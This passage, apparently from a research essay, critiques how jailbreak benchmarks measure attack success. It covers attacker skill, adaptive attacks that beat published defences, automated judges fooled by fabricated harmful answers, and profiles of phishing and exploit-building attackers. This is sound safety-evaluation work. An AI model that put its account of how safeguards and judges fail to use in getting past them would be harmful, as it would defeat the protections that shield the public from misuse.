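The attacker's skill can also change how models compare. Timm and colleagues found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 as for Gemini 3.1 Pro when they combined techniques at random, but only 1.7 times as many when an expert chose the combinations. Grok's safeguards therefore look much worse than Gemini's against a beginner but only somewhat worse against an expert.

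Attackers who adapt to a defence can be far more successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and others, who tailored their attacks to 12 published defences and got past them more than 90 per cent of the time. The original reports had put the success rates near zero. Those rates may have been accurate for attackers who knew nothing about the defence, but attackers will probably soon learn about a defence if it is popular.

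### Whether the answer would help anyone

Mazeika and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model tries to write malicious software, even if it gets the code wrong. They do this to separate a model's willingness to help from its ability. That is reasonable for a test of refusals, but it makes the success rate a poor measure of harm.

HarmBench considered whether an attacker could do without the model. One researcher searched Google for answers to 20 requests from each of three sets. The searches found answers to 50 per cent of the requests from AdvBench, 55 per cent of those from another older set, and none of the HarmBench requests that came with specific background material. This was a small test of one substitute by one person, but few benchmark designers seem to have done even that much.

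Souly and colleagues wanted to give credit only for useful answers. They had tried to reproduce a jailbreak with a claimed success rate of 43 per cent against GPT-4, and found that the answers were mostly empty or incoherent. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, scores each answer as:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. The researchers compared several scoring methods with people's ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, checking only for phrases of refusal overstated the success of jailbreaks by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT score overstated it by 0.01.

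However, Souly and colleagues chose requests that anybody with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. This makes the answers easy to check and safe to publish, but even a perfect score shows only that a model saved the attacker about an hour of research. StrongREJECT is a good test of whether a jailbreak works, but it can't measure much uplift.

Many later researchers still used cruder scoring methods, and Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of method matters. One family of attacks succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time when they checked only for refusal phrases, but 2.7 per cent when a model applied the StrongREJECT criteria. The change moved it from first to last among the eight attacks. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final answers only repeated the request.

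A fluent answer can also be false. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that many apparent jailbreaks had produced invented content. *Confusion is the Final Barrier* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether automated judges would notice, by replacing all the facts in harmful answers with fabrications while keeping the menacing tone. Four models using the judging instructions from JailbreakBench classed 98 to 100 per cent of these useless answers as successful jailbreaks. When Chao and colleagues tested their chosen judge for JailbreakBench, it agreed with human experts 91 per cent of the time, but those tests weren't designed to catch convincing but false answers.

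Yan and colleagues also asked the four models true-or-false questions about making drugs and weapons and about financial fraud. The models got about 65 per cent right, against 50 for guessing. These were older models, including GPT-4o, and today's would surely score higher. The judges' weakness is the more lasting problem, because a judge that can't recognise false answers can't measure how much a more knowledgeable model helps an attacker.

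Mistakes by a judge can also create apparent differences between models that are equally easy to jailbreak. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half the attacks on each of two models succeed, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of each model's answers correctly. But it misses more successes on the first model and raises more false alarms on the second, so it reports success rates of 46 per cent for the first and 60 per cent for the second.

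Some newer benchmarks try to measure what an answer adds. *SciHazard* (2026) gives a refusal zero and scores other answers as:

score = hazard × (executability + new risk) ÷ 8

Hazard is rated from 1 to 5, and executability and new risk from 1 to 4. Because the formula adds executability to new risk, an answer that is perfectly usable but contributes nothing new still gets five-eighths of the maximum score. By the marginal-risk argument, that answer does almost no additional harm. What counts as new also depends on the reader, since a specialist may already know what an undergraduate would need a week to find.

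### A template for the attacker

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that, before comparing success rates, researchers write down what counts as success, which goals attackers have and how common each one is, and the conditions under which attackers work. Promptfoo, a company that makes testing software, gives similar advice in *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, which lists nine questions on topics such as the number of tries, the judge and the success rate without a jailbreak. None of the questions is about who the attacker is or what they would do if the attack failed.

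Opportunity theories of crime can supply those entries. A benchmark could state the crime, the step in the crime script, and the attacker's skill, budget, motive, access and best substitute, with the evidence for each. The table below does this for a small gang that steals passwords.

| Entry | Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crime and script step | Phishing; building the web page that collects passwords | Good: phishing appears among the activity for which Anthropic banned accounts |
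| Skill | Can run a program but not repair one | Fair: Hughes and colleagues found many such people on forums |
| Budget | $300 and two weeks of evenings | Weak: a guess, based on forum schemes that earned a few hundred dollars a week |
| Motive | Extra profit over the next-best scheme | Fair: theory, plus forum users' complaints about money |
| Access | An ordinary account, and another from a reseller after a ban | Good: Anthropic found a reseller with more than a dozen customers |
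| Best substitute | An open-weight model or a ready-made page | Fair: British officials say attackers use open models, but nobody has measured what this gang would lose |

The expert case is a group that turns newly published security fixes into attacks, like the one Google reported in November.

| Entry | Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crime and script step | Data theft; turning a security fix into a working exploit | Good: Google reported an automated attack that included this step |
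| Skill | Can build and repair software that runs AI agents | Fair: an inference from the attack, since Google didn't identify the attackers |
| Budget | $20,000 and three days for each fix | Weak: the money is a guess, and the time depends on how quickly victims install the fix |
| Motive | The sale or ransom value of the data | Weak: an assumption |
| Access | Several accounts and some stolen keys | Fair: Anthropic has seen other skilled attackers use both |
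| Best substitute | The open-weight GLM-5.3, at roughly $1,000 per exploit | Good: Ament and colleagues measured this for the Firefox browser |

These two descriptions lead to different tests. For the phishing gang, the testers should be people who can't program. They should work evenings for two weeks, use any jailbreaks they can find or buy, and face a delay whenever the developer would have banned them. They succeed if the page works. For the expert group, the testers should bring their own software and adapt it to the model's answers. They succeed if the exploit works within three days, so a safeguard that fails on the fifth day still stops this attacker.

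Because blocked attackers may switch, the testers should also attempt the same task with the best substitute and report both results.

The weak entries are also useful, because they show what a developer needs to find out. For example, the budget is a guess in both tables, and a developer could improve the estimate for the phishing gang by recording how long banned users had kept trying.

### How the attacker can change a ranking

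Suppose 900 casual misusers and ten experts attack two models. A casual misuser who succeeds does one unit of harm, and an expert who succeeds does 500. Anyone who fails gives up.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Casual misusers who succeed | 9 (1%) | 90 (10%) |
| Experts who succeed | 10 (100%) | 5 (50%) |
| Share of all misusers who succeed | 2.1% | 10.4% |
| Total harm | 5,009 | 2,590 |

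Model X looks five times as safe if we count people, but it allows almost twice as much harm. X would score better on a benchmark of simple attacks, because the results would mostly reflect casual misusers.

The ranking by harm depends on how much more harm experts do than casual misusers. If an expert does h times as much, the totals are 9 + 10h for X and 90 + 5h for Y. Y is safer when h is above 16.2, but h may not be that high for sexual images of real people.

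The ranking also depends on what the blocked experts do next. If the five whom Y stops have a substitute that lets them do half as much harm, Y's total rises from 2,590 to 3,840, which is still lower than X's. If the substitute is as good as the model, Y's total rises to 5,090 and X is slightly safer. The ranking changes only if the substitute lets experts do at least 97 per cent as much harm as the model would, but that is plausible for a task that open-weight models already do well.

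### Objections to describing the attacker

Nobody knows how many misusers of each kind there are, so any benchmark that weights its results by type of attacker will rely partly on guesses. An unweighted average also relies on a guess. The benchmark by Chao and colleagues has ten requests in each of ten categories, so averaging over all of them gives every category equal weight, which hardly anyone would choose after looking at the evidence on real misusers.

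Some conclusions also hold even when much is uncertain. With the harms in the example, Y is safer on average, at 340 units of harm to 509, even if only one of the 901 misusers is an expert. When the ranking depends on an unknown number, the testers can report the value at which the ranking changes, as with the 16.2 above.

A harder problem is that experts are scarce. Suppose a developer tests two models, X and Y, with ten experts each, and all ten succeed against X but only five against Y. The true success rate could plausibly be from 69 to 100 per cent for X and from 19 to 81 per cent for Y. These ranges overlap, so the developer couldn't be confident that Y is safer. At $200 an hour, ten experts working three eight-hour days would cost $48,000 per model, which a leading developer can easily afford but many university researchers can't.

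The mix of attackers also changes. Beginners get better tools, new open-weight models give misusers better alternatives, and safeguards drive some people away. If 800 of the 900 casual misusers left Y for a competitor, the success rate among those who remained would rise from 10.4 to 13.6 per cent, even though Y's safeguards hadn't changed. A developer that tracked only this average would think its model had become easier to jailbreak.

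Testers should date each attacker description and publish separate results for each type of attacker. Others can then change the weight given to each type as better evidence appears, without repeating the tests. They would need new tests only if the attackers' abilities or the safeguards changed, for example after someone released a ready-made attack framework.

The most worrying objection is that a developer could pass a benchmark by choosing a weak attacker. Almost any model will look safe against somebody who has no money and gives up after three tries. An outside body, such as a government institute, could prevent this by setting a few standard attackers for every developer to use. Requiring evidence for each part of the attacker's description would also help, since readers could see when a developer had no reason to assume that its attacker gives up so soon.

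Testers should also report a worst case, meaning the best result that skilled people can get with generous time and tools. For casual misusers, the report would show 1 per cent for X and 10 per cent for Y. For experts, it would show 100 and 50 per cent, along with the hours the fastest expert needed. A developer could still emphasise whichever figure it liked, but readers would see the others too.

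Safety benchmarks should measure more than the worst case. The UK AI Security Institute's specialists have found universal jailbreaks in every round of their testing, so a benchmark that recorded only whether the best attacker eventually succeeded would give nearly every model the same result. Developers would also get no credit for stopping fraudsters and harassers. For weapons that could kill thousands of people, though, the worst case should count for more than any average.

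### The attackers in developers' frameworks

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. The versions published in 2025 already describe some attackers, mostly by skill or resources.

| Framework | Less capable attacker | More capable attacker |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A novice with a basic relevant technical background who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat | An expert who wants to develop a highly dangerous new one |
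| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | A person or group with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, who wants a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | A moderately resourced state programme with expert teams |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Someone with low to medium resources who could cause severe harm with such a weapon | No separate level for these weapons |

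The "novice" in these frameworks is far more skilled than most people on open crime forums. That makes sense for weapons, since someone with no scientific training is unlikely to succeed even with a model's help. But a developer can't use the same novice to test its safeguards against fraud or harassment, which these frameworks mostly leave to ordinary usage policies.

OpenAI is unusually clear about what an attacker would use in place of the model. It compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. To judge whether a safeguard prevents harm today, OpenAI would also need to compare the model with current substitutes.

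The frameworks are much vaguer about how long these people would keep trying and how much they could spend. Clymer and colleagues gave figures for both for the novices in their example. Such figures would let outsiders check whether a developer's testers had worked as long and spent as much as the attackers they were meant to represent.
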